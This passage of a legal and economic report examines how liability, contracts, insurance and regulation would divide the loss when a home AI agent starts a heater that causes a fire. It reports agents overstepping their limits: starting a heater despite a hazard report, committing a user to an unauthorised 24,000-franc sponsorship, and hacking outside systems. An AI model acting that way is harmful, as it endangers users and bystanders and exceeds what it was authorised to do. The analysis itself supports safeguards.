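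In Europe, where judges normally decide these cases, the neighbour would collect 140,000 however the court divided the fault. The shift in fault would matter most in Florida, where the user's percentage is deducted from what the companies owe. Lawyers for both victims there should ask the judge to instruct the jury, before it assigns percentages, that the agent's conduct counts as part of the deployer's product.

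## Settling the split in advance through contracts, insurance and product approval

A court had to divide the loss from the heater fire by percentages of fault because the companies had not agreed on a split beforehand. Companies often do agree on one in advance, though few people read the terms until something goes wrong.

### What a contract can change

An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party to a contract. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Both can shift a loss between companies, but under Article 15 of the Directive, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news report, applies this rule to companies that sell agents under their own brand.

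Article 15 protects only claims that the Directive covers. ActuIA also reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves. Article 15 wouldn't help them, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

American law has no general equivalent. Under the Restatement of 1998, a disclaimer doesn't defeat a product claim for personal injury, but the user in the heater fire lost only property, so the deployer's terms of use could reduce the user's claim for 60,000. They can't reduce the neighbour's claim for 140,000 in either America or Europe, because the neighbour never agreed to them.

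### What two model developers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to companies that build products on its models, cover customers only against claims that their paid use of the service infringed someone's intellectual property. They would not cover a claim over a fire, for example. They also exclude intellectual property claims to the extent that these arise from combining the model with another company's technology.

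The customer's indemnity to Anthropic is broader and covers claims "related to" its own or its users' inputs, as well as claims over uses that break Anthropic's policies. The customer also has to decide where a human should review the model's output before it is used. Apart from the indemnities, each side's liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence or strict product liability.

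OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers had a similar structure, except that the customer had to cover any claim related to its "Customer Applications", which would plainly include a heating agent. The 12-month cap had exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents, the version dated 1 January 2026 kept the cap and the intellectual property indemnity.

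OpenAI also sells agents, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf. Users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", and they use connected apps at their own risk. In Europe, OpenAI couldn't use these terms to escape a claim under the Directive, though it could still argue that a user who ignored them was careless. OpenAI's terms for app developers make the company behind a connected service responsible for that service's security and integrity, so a heater maker that connected its own server to ChatGPT would be responsible for that server.

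Consumers sometimes give indemnities too. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which users agree to cover Anthropic for losses from their breach of its terms, and counts similar clauses on 233 platforms. A deployer might use such a clause to recover from the user what it paid the neighbour. Article 15 doesn't clearly forbid this, since the neighbour has already received the money, but European law on unfair consumer terms probably would.

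### What Google asks of home developers

Device makers that connect products to Google Home agree to defend and indemnify Google against claims related to their products and services, and not to hold Google responsible for anyone else's mistakes on the platform. Google provides the platform "as is", does not promise to report defects, and declares void any conflicting terms from the device maker.

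These terms incorporate Google's general terms for its programming interfaces, which cap Google's liability at what the developer paid for the interface in the previous six months, or zero if the interface was free (Google, 2021). The general terms also ban uses in which a failure could lead to death or injury. Read literally, this ban would exclude every connected heater. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because its examples are nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life support, and because Google has separate rules for household devices that get hot.

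In its policies for home developers, Google asks for a safety certificate for any device that poses a heightened risk. It requires a second check by the user before operations such as unlocking a door or turning off a camera, but doesn't mention turning on a heater. It also bans apps that use its Home APIs from putting users' physical safety at risk, "including algorithmically adjusting user devices such as thermostat settings".

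That ban is awkward now that Google invites outside agents to control thermostats. Google would presumably say that the ban covers only dangerous adjustments. On that reading, the agent in the heater fire broke the rule, but agents may still turn a thermostat down by a degree.

Another rule lets these apps keep data for no more than ten days. If a deployer's software follows that rule automatically, it could delete the records of the fire before the neighbour has found a lawyer.

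It is also unclear who accepts Google's terms when an agent connects through Home MCP. According to Constantin, the user creates the Google Cloud project, so the user rather than the deployer may be the "developer" who agrees to indemnify Google. Google's general terms require only businesses to indemnify it, but its home-developer terms have no such limit.

Google, which makes Nest devices, acknowledges in its *Nest Additional Terms of Service* that local law may give owners guarantees beyond those in the contract. Its *Device Access Program Terms of Service*, which cover outside software that controls Nest devices, exclude other companies' terms. If a deployer's standard terms do the same, a court may have to decide which terms apply.

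| Terms | Who covers whom | Cap on other liability | Rule on dangerous uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business customers | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims related to inputs and policy breaches | 12 months' fees | The customer decides where human review is needed |
| OpenAI, business customers (2025) | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims related to its applications | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | The customer judges whether output is suitable |
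| Google, home developers | The developer covers Google | Six months' payments, under the general terms | No risk to users' physical safety |

### The heater fire under these contracts

Suppose the companies in the heater fire had used similar terms, and the deployer had paid the developer 10,000 in fees over the past year. Without a contract, the deployer would bear 80,000 of the loss and the developer 30,000.

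Under a promise like the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the deployer also has to pay the developer's 30,000, because the agent is the deployer's application. Under Anthropic's wording, the developer would argue that the neighbour's claim relates to an input, the camera summary. The deployer would reply that the claim is about what the model did with the summary. The deployer's argument is better because every output follows from some input, so the developer's reading would make the deployer cover almost any claim about the model.

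If only the cap applies, the result depends on whom the victims sue. A deployer that has paid both victims can recover no more than 10,000 from the developer, and the developer might argue that it owes nothing because the contract excludes indirect losses. But if the heater's maker has paid the neighbour, the maker can recover 21,000 directly from the developer, because it never signed the contract and isn't bound by the cap. The deployer then needs only 9,000 from the developer for the user's claim, which is below the cap.

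| Contract between deployer and developer | Deployer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Deployer covers claims about its application | 110,000 | 0 |
| Cap only; deployer pays both victims first | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Cap only; heater's maker pays the neighbour first | 80,000 | 30,000 |

The heater's maker has a contract with the platform but none with the deployer or the developer. It has to rely on its legal right of recourse, and can't use a contract to make either company keep logs or warn it about near misses.

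The platform owes the victims nothing, but suppose it spends 20,000 on lawyers before the court dismisses the neighbour's claim against it. It could seek that money from the heater's maker under the home-developer terms, and it might also seek it from the user who set up the agent's connection. Both may have promised to pay, but neither promise includes a rule for sharing the bill.

The deployer's promise to indemnify the developer is also worthless if the deployer is bankrupt, and the neighbour can still collect from the developer. The developer would have been better protected by requiring the deployer to buy insurance.

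### Insurance in 2026

A business normally insures itself against fires and injuries with a general liability policy. In January 2026, new optional exclusions for generative AI became available from Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use. The broadest excludes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. The deployer might argue that a heater command is neither content nor a response, but a court could easily call it a response to the user's request.

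The exclusion could also leave the heater's maker without cover. It refers to the cause of the damage, not to who made the AI, so an insurer could refuse to pay for a fire that another company's agent started. Even a heater company that has never used AI should check its policy for this clause.

Software companies often also buy professional liability and cyber policies, but these usually exclude injury and physical damage. A deployer could hold three policies and still have no cover for a fire, because the general liability policy excludes claims involving AI and the other two exclude physical damage. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has also drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional and management liability.

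Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Many such products grew out of guarantees that a model would perform as promised, so a deployer should check that its policy also covers physical damage, such as a fire in a flat.

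An insurer could make safer agents cheaper to run. In the invented comparison used earlier to test the agent's design, the agent as sold caused 12 fires in ten million starts, and the one with an obstruction check caused five. At 200,000 per fire, the check reduces the expected loss per start from 0.24 to 0.10. If a home starts its heater 200 times a year and the deployer pays 40 per cent of each loss, the check reduces the deployer's expected cost from 19.20 to 8 a year. An insurer that knew these figures could charge 11.20 less a year for each home with the safer agent. In reality, fires are too few to give insurers reliable figures, which helps explain why some would rather exclude the risk.

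Home insurance protects victims much better. An ordinary policy covers fire no matter who or what switched on the heater, and it usually pays even if the policyholder was careless. German insurers can pay less if the policyholder was grossly negligent, though many policies waive this right. The 2026 exclusions apply to business policies.

If both households are insured, their insurers pay the neighbour 140,000 and the user 60,000, less any deductible, and can then take over their claims against the companies. The liability part of the user's policy should also cover the 35,000 that the user may owe towards the neighbour's loss. The lawsuits described so far would then mostly be between insurers.

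This doesn't help a tenant without insurance, and it doesn't fully compensate someone who is burned. If the companies' insurers exclude AI and the companies have no money, the home insurers can't recover what they paid, and everyone's premiums may rise to cover the losses from unsafe agents.

### How separate companies share control of an insulin pump

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates products in which one company's software controls another company's device. People with type 1 diabetes, for example, need insulin to lower their blood sugar, but too much can cause unconsciousness or death. Many wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and a program reads the sensor, calculates a dose and commands the pump.

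Between 2018 and 2019 the FDA created separate classes in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations for the sensor (section 862.1355), the pump (section 880.5730) and the program (section 862.1356). A company can therefore get clearance for a pump without building the sensor or the program. The sensor has to meet numerical limits. For example, the company must show with 95 per cent confidence that more than 87 per cent of readings across the sensor's whole range are within 20 per cent of the true blood value.

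The pump's maker has to publish nothing to the world at large, but it needs a tested interface specification and a procedure for sharing it with companies that connect to the pump. The interface must:

- authenticate the connected device;
- transmit data securely and accurately;
- share the information about the pump's state that the controller needs; and
- keep the pump operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits.

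Both the pump and the program need a safe response to a lost connection. The regulation for the program gives the example of returning to a preset safe dose rate. The manufacturer has to test what happens during the interruption and after the connection returns.

Both must also store a record of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, and the pump also records every dose. Under the regulation, the pump's record is for auditing communications between the devices and sharing information with the companies responsible for them. If the heater and the agent had kept matching records, the neighbour's expert could have compared them in an afternoon.

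Complaints fall under the FDA's general rules for device makers. Under Part 803, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have also incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. If a manufacturer finds that another organisation contributed to a complaint, the standard requires it to exchange the relevant information with that organisation.

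The twiist system, which the FDA cleared in 2024, shows how this works. DEKA developed the pump, the non-profit Tidepool supplies the dosing software, and the system can use an Abbott glucose sensor. Tidepool's software began as Loop, which patients and their families wrote and shared for free. Tidepool spent about two years getting its own version through FDA review, which ended in January 2023. The twiist did not go on sale until 2025.

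Loop's automatic changes to the insulin rate are temporary. If the software stops sending them, the pump goes back to the rate the patient programmed. Similarly, a heater could run for 30 minutes after an agent's command and then stop unless the agent renewed it.

The rules don't prevent every failure. In 2024 Tandem, another pump company, had to correct a phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. But the reports let Tandem and the FDA connect the app's fault with pumps shutting down in different homes.

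FDA clearance doesn't decide who pays. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let injured patients bring state-law claims over a device the FDA had cleared. The companies still need contracts and insurance, but clearance gives them much better records to use in a dispute.

### What household devices could borrow

The most useful idea is to approve types of device instead of pairs of companies. Under section 862.1356, the dosing program may normally command only pumps in the matching class. A standards body could likewise define an "agent-ready" heater, and a platform could let agents start only heaters that had passed the tests for that standard. Testing every pairing of 50 agents with 200 heaters would take 10,000 tests, but testing each product once would take 250.

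If a maker's heater passed such a test, the Directive's consent rule would treat the maker as only supporting an open standard, so the maker could take part without becoming liable for an agent's defects.

| Insulin-device rule | Version for a heater | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe after bad data or a lost connection | Limit the power and duration of remote starts, and stop unless the agent renews the command | Little for new heaters; some users lose long heating runs |
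| Record commands and faults on both sides | Keep a year of matching logs | Very little storage; some loss of privacy |
| Share and test the interface | Test each heater and agent once against a common standard | Laboratory fees and later launches |
| Exchange information about complaints | Give each company a contact for reports of overheating | Staff time, especially for small companies |
| Prove clinical performance | Study how people use the product at home | Too high for most appliances |

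The logs would be cheap to store. A heater that creates 100 records a day, at 200 bytes each, would produce 7.3 megabytes a year. The FDA's standard fee for reviewing a device like these was about $26,000 in 2026, or 26 cents per heater for a company that sells 100,000. Studies, paperwork and delay cost far more, and two years of review would be hard to justify for a lamp. Full approval might be reasonable for the few household products that can injure someone within seconds of a wrong command.

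These rules would not have enabled the heater to detect that laundry was touching it. The deployer would still need to check the camera summary, and a good test for "agent-ready" products should include that situation.

### A checklist for each company

| Company | What to do | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test whether the model acts on hazards reported by other tools, and give deployers the results | The developer and deployer each assume the other has tested for blocked heaters |
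| Developer | Require deployers to insure the indemnities they give | A bankrupt deployer's promise turns out to be worthless |
| Deployer | Check recent camera and sensor reports before every heating command | The agent starts a heater it has just read is touching laundry |
| Deployer | Stop automatic deletion as soon as anyone reports an accident | The log disappears after ten days |
| Deployer | Get the insurer's written confirmation that it covers fires started by the agent | Every policy excludes the loss for a different reason |
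| Device maker | Build limits on remote starts into the heater | A lost connection or bad command leaves it running |
| Device maker | Ask the platform for notice before it admits new kinds of agents | Owners get no warning that outside software can start their heaters |
| Device maker | Check whether its liability policy excludes damage from other companies' AI | The maker loses cover because of an agent it never approved |
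| Platform | Check that heaters are registered as heaters; Google's policies mention one set up as a dimmable light | An agent treats a fire hazard like a lamp |
| Platform | Pass reports of dangerous commands to both the deployer and the device maker | One company knows about near misses that another could prevent |
| Platform | State who gives the indemnity when a user connects an agent | A private user unknowingly agrees to pay the platform's legal costs |

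## Proposals for where the loss should fall

Contracts and insurance only move a loss that the law has already placed on somebody. Economists who study accidents would usually place it on the least-cost avoider, the person or company that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That party then has a reason to pay for safety whenever prevention costs less than the accidents it would prevent.

### Who can prevent the fire most cheaply

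The economic aim of liability rules is to minimise the combined cost of precautions and accidents. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares how the basic rules affect behaviour. If nobody is liable, victims have to protect themselves and companies have little reason to be careful. Strict liability gives companies a reason to be careful but leaves victims with little. Under negligence, a company takes the care the law requires and any remaining loss falls on the victim, so both have a reason to be careful. But a deployer that meets the standard pays nothing, even if its agent starts millions of heaters and some of them still cause fires.

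The invented comparison used earlier to test the agent's design can show who should pay. For a home that starts its heater 200 times a year, checking for obstructions cuts the expected annual loss from 48 to 20.

Suppose the check sends the user a confirmation prompt when the camera shows something against the heater, and costs 6 a year, including the user's time. A one-hour limit built into the heater costs 4 a year and prevents a quarter of the fires.

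| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Fires a year per 100,000 homes | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Time limit only | 4 | 18 | 36 | 40 |
| Confirmation prompt only | 6 | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| Both | 10 | 7.5 | 15 | 25 |

*Costs and losses are per home per year.*

The time limit is cheaper to add, but the deployer is the least-cost avoider because its prompt prevents far more fires. If one company must bear the whole loss, it should be the deployer, which would then add the prompt and bring the total down to 26. If the heater's maker bore it instead, the maker would add the time limit, the deployer would do nothing, and the total would be 40.

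The lowest total, 25, requires both companies to act, but no fixed split of the losses will make both do so, because the shares they would need to bear add up to more than 100 per cent. Once the prompt is in place, the time limit saves another 5 a year, so the maker will spend 4 on it only if it bears more than 80 per cent of the losses. The deployer will spend 6 on a prompt that saves 21 only if it bears at least 29 per cent.

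A test for defects avoids this problem. If each company has to pay for the fires that its missing precaution would have prevented, the maker pays 5 a year for omitting a limit that costs 4, and the deployer pays 21 for omitting a prompt that costs 6, so both companies take the precautions. Somebody still has to bear the remaining loss of 15 a year. If the deployer bears it, it passes the cost on in its subscription price, and people who get little use from the agent may cancel.

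Small changes in these figures can alter the answer. If the time limit cost 6 instead of 4, the total with both precautions would be 27, and the prompt alone would be better. A court won't have figures this exact for a real heater.

According to the Coase theorem, the companies could in theory reach the best result by themselves, whatever the liability rule. A deployer that bore the whole loss could pay the maker 4 to add the limit and save 5. Herbosch doubts that the theorem works well for AI agents, because experiments haven't adequately confirmed it and unpredictable systems make bargaining harder. In the heater fire, the two companies have never been in contact.

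### Strict liability for developers

The developer chooses the training data, the model's design and its safeguards. It can correct a dangerous tendency in every agent that runs on the model at once. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, calls the developer the least-cost avoider for such reasons, and adds that the developer can spread the cost through its prices. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at a Senate hearing on 30 September to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

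But in Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents*, "developer" covers everyone who helped build the agent, and "deployer" means whoever chooses to use it, such as a doctor or a driver. In the heater fire, the company that trained the model and the company that sold the agent are therefore both developers, and the user is the deployer. Herbosch's argument supports making both companies pay, but doesn't show that the one that trained the model should pay more than the seller. The seller had the camera summary and could have blocked the command with ordinary code.

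Liability can also discourage a developer from investigating dangers, so the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues against relying on it alone. If an internal test showed that the model often starts blocked heaters, the neighbour could use the result as strong evidence in a negligence case, whereas a developer that never ran the test would have nothing to disclose.

Strict liability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A developer that has to pay either way saves money by finding the fault first, but the test results could still help a victim prove that the model caused the harm. A legal duty to test would be a more direct solution. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended at the same hearing that the law require evaluations while companies develop models and use them internally.

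### Liability for deployers

The company that sells a heating agent chose to connect a general-purpose model to appliances that can start fires. It also controls the confirmations, and in the worked example it can prevent the most fires.

Yao reaches a similar result by asking how the user and the agent divided the planning. If the user controls every step, Yao treats the agent as a tool and applies ordinary product law. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and isn't normally liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent replaces the user's goal with a different one, Yao would make the developer strictly liable.

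One of Yao's examples comes from a March 2026 New York Times report. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay that, but eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's view, the man had authorised the goal but not the payment, so the companies behind the agent may be liable if they set no spending cap and didn't require confirmation.

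Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard based on cases like this. Before any high-risk action, the agent would have to describe its plan and get the user's approval. It would also have to show how certain its recommendations were, check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody could secretly change. A court could check for these features without judging how well the model reasoned. The agent in the heater fire would fail this standard because it started the heater without asking.

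Yao concedes that users may get used to approving everything, and that nobody has tested whether the standard would work. Yao often assigns liability to "the developer or deployer" without choosing between them, so the standard wouldn't help a court decide whether the deployer should bear 80,000 and the developer 30,000.

Making the deployer bear the loss also raises practical objections. A small deployer may not have the money to cover it, and can't easily guard against a fault in the model that the developer hasn't disclosed.

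Herbosch rejects strict liability as too inflexible for a business that only runs an agent, such as the holiday-letting company. The business's duty of care would instead grow with what it knew about the agent. The company should bear much of the loss if the seller had warned that the agent ignored camera reports and the company still let it heat rooms that nobody had checked. It should bear much less if the seller had promised that the agent checked for obstructions. This would give sellers a reason to disclose their agents' limits, though some might only write longer warnings.

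### Liability for device makers

A limit built into the heater works whether the dangerous command comes from an agent, an attacker or a child with a phone. It also protects against future agents. Without it, every deployer would have to guard against dangerous commands separately.

The scholarly proposals contain little about this option. Herbosch considers only the developer, the deployer and the victim, but notes in a footnote that the analysis can include others. None of Yao's four cases involves a physical device.

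The main objection is that people who never use agents would have to pay for the protection. Suppose the time limit requires a part in every heater, but agents operate only one heater in ten. The limit then costs 40 a year per agent-operated heater and saves at most 12. It would be worth adding only if it also prevented enough fires started by people.

A maker that had to pay for every agent's mistakes might also block all outside agents. This would prevent some fires, but it would limit owners to the maker's own app or assistant and reduce competition for large companies that make both agents and devices. A narrower rule would avoid most of this harm. The maker would pay if its heater lacked a reasonable limit, but not for defects in an agent it had no part in.

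### Responsibility for users

On the day of the fire, the user could have prevented it with less effort than anyone else, because moving a drying rack takes less than a minute. The user also chose the agent and gave it access to the heater.

Herbosch argues that it matters whether people chose to rely on an agent. They use it because they expect to benefit, and they can decide how far to trust it. If they bear their own losses, they have a reason to use it carefully and to choose a better one. If someone replaces their lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings, Herbosch thinks it would be wrong to put all the blame on the developer.

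This works only if people understand the risks, and a company can't fully explain a system whose behaviour it can't fully predict. Herbosch therefore favours strict liability for complex systems, even towards people who chose to use them, with damages reduced if they were careless. In the heater fire, the user would recover 45,000 of the 60,000, as calculated earlier.

Making users pay more might not prevent many fires. Someone who forgets that they left laundry against a heater is already risking their own home, and a larger bill is unlikely to make them less forgetful.

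The argument from choice doesn't apply to outsiders. Herbosch gives the example of a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. The cyclist didn't choose the technology and may not have known it was there. The neighbour is in the same position. Leaving them with the 140,000 loss would serve no economic purpose, because they couldn't see the heater or turn off the agent. Herbosch would let such victims claim against both the people behind the system and whoever chose to use it.

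Some users deliberately let an agent act without asking. Yao would count this against them if they understood the specific risk, but wouldn't treat it as permission for everything the agent does. A user should bear more of the loss if they turned off heating confirmations after reading that the agent might start a blocked heater, but not if they tapped "autonomous mode" during a setup that didn't mention heaters.

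### No-fault compensation

A compensation fund could pay the neighbour quickly, without anyone proving a defect or arguing about percentages. It would help most where the liable company has no money. It could, for example, cover the 56,000 the neighbour lost in the Florida calculation. Yao accepts that funds and mandatory insurance suit such gaps better than a fault rule does.

Herbosch gives another reason to share the loss more widely. AI systems can benefit people who don't pay for them, for instance if self-driving cars make the roads safer for everyone. If companies had to pay for all the harm but could charge for only some of the benefits, they might not develop useful systems. Herbosch suggests combining strict liability with mandatory insurance or public subsidies. This argument makes more sense for self-driving cars or drug research than for a heating agent, which mostly benefits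 the subscriber.

Yao's main objection is that a fund determines who pays but not who was responsible, so companies may become careless. Suppose a fund charges every deployer 48 a year for each home. A deployer that adds the confirmation prompt spends 6 and saves the fund 28, but still pays the fund 48. If the fund charged only 20 for agents with the prompt, adding it would leave the deployer 22 better off. To reward such precautions, the fund would have to inspect agents and adjust its charges, much as a good insurer would.

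### Adjusting existing law

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch argues that today's agents are similar enough to ordinary products that the law needs only targeted changes. Two of the suggested changes could affect liability for the heater fire.

One proposal comes from medical malpractice law. When it is unclear whether better treatment would have saved a patient, some courts award the total loss multiplied by the chance that the doctor's mistake caused it. Suppose the neighbour's loss is 140,000, and tests show that a missing instruction would have prevented 40 per cent of the dangerous starts. Under the usual American standard, "more likely than not", the neighbour would recover nothing from the deployer on that ground. With compensation for the lost chance, they would get 56,000.

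The change could also reduce awards. In the test runs imagined earlier, the instruction prevented 55 of 60 dangerous starts. The neighbour would normally recover the full 140,000, but would get only about 128,333 if the court multiplied the loss by that fraction. Courts could avoid this by using the method only where the chance that the instruction would have prevented the loss was below half.

The other suggestion is to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect. If the model ignored the drying rack because its developer had trained it on too few examples of blocked appliances, the developer would be liable without the neighbour having to propose a safer design. But an expert could describe almost any mistake by a model as a gap in its training data, so this targeted change might make developers liable for nearly every mistake. The neighbour would also need access to the data to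 prove the gap.

### The bills in Congress

In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that American law covers agents that act unexpectedly. Several members of Congress want to change the law, but any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

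Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it remains a bill. It would classify AI systems as products, according to the announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Someone suing over harm caused by an AI agent would then no longer have to argue from cases about mushroom books and aeronautical charts that software is a product.

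Despite the label, the bill's standard is close to negligence. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a critical article, the bill makes developers liable when their "failure to exercise reasonable care" causes harm. In the heater fire, the neighbour would still have to show that the model's developer had been careless. The deployer would probably count as a developer too, since it built an AI system on top of the model. The bill's announced terms don't cover an uninvolved device maker, so state law would still govern the claim over the heater.

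The bipartisan proposals of autumn 2026 came after AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on such attacks. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, gives its name as the AI Agent Accountability Act and describes its terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, and would create both civil and criminal liability:

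- Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

Hawley told the Senate hearing that agents are "a product" and that companies that build them recklessly should pay. But this bill would not make anyone pay for the heater fire, because the user had given the agent access and no hacking took place. It could apply if an agent broke into a stranger's heater, but even then it would cover the people who build and operate agents, not the heater's maker.

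Senators also discussed a broader "duty of care" for AI developers. In Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Senate aide and a lobbyist say the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The draft was still under negotiation in mid-September.

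As described, the duty of care covers what developers must prove to the government and gives victims no new claim. It could hurt the neighbour's case if it overrode AB 316, the California law that stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a separate bill that would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. In September they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Public testing would reduce the risk that developers avoid looking for dangers, but the testing bill wouldn't decide who pays for a fire. Its tests would concern major risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, so they might never cover an agent operating a device like a drying rack.

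Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a proposal in the House of Representatives, comes closer to the neighbour's problem because it would make it easier for third parties such as the neighbour to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It was still a draft when Trahan presented it on 7 October (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

These proposals face political resistance. At the September hearing, most of the other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stayed closer to President Trump's position and stressed competition with China. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding", but a victim would not be able to enforce them in court.

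### The dispute over the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who sue under national fault law, and withdrew it in 2025. One of its main ideas was a presumption of causation. As Herbosch describes it, a victim who proved the harm and the defendant's fault would not have had to prove the link between them.

On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about bringing back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She also wants a liability act to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a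 Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

Neither side's main argument is entirely convincing. From 9 December, the Product Liability Directive treats software much as van Sparrentak wants, at least when a defective AI product injures someone or damages private property. Kokalari could have cited that directive too, because the AI Act mainly regulates companies and doesn't set up a compensation system for victims.

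A revived AI Liability Directive would still help in cases that the product rules don't cover. If the holiday-letting company carelessly left its agent unsupervised, a neighbour could use the presumption to connect that carelessness to the fire. A company that owned the burnt flat could benefit too, since it can't claim under the product rules. Van Sparrentak's wider proposal might also cover harm from agents that companies are testing but haven't yet put on the market.

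In the heater fire, the neighbour can already use the product rules, so a presumption about fault in the use of AI would add little. The presumption also might not cover the maker of an ordinary heater. Parliament can ask for a new proposal, but normally only the Commission can make one, and the Commission withdrew the earlier one as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

| Proposal | Last reported status | Who would pay for the heater fire | Does it cover an uninvolved device maker? |
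|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | The developer and probably the deployer, if they were careless | No; state law would still govern the heater |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Nobody, because no hacking took place | No; it covers agents' operators and developers |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Nobody directly | No; it concerns AI developers |
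| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Awaiting a vote in September 2026 | Nobody | No; it concerns tests of advanced AI |
| CLAIM Act | Draft in October 2026 | Most likely the developer | No; it concerns claims against AI developers |
| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025; some members of Parliament want it back | Nobody new, unless a business ran the agent carelessly | Not obviously; the heater itself contains no AI |
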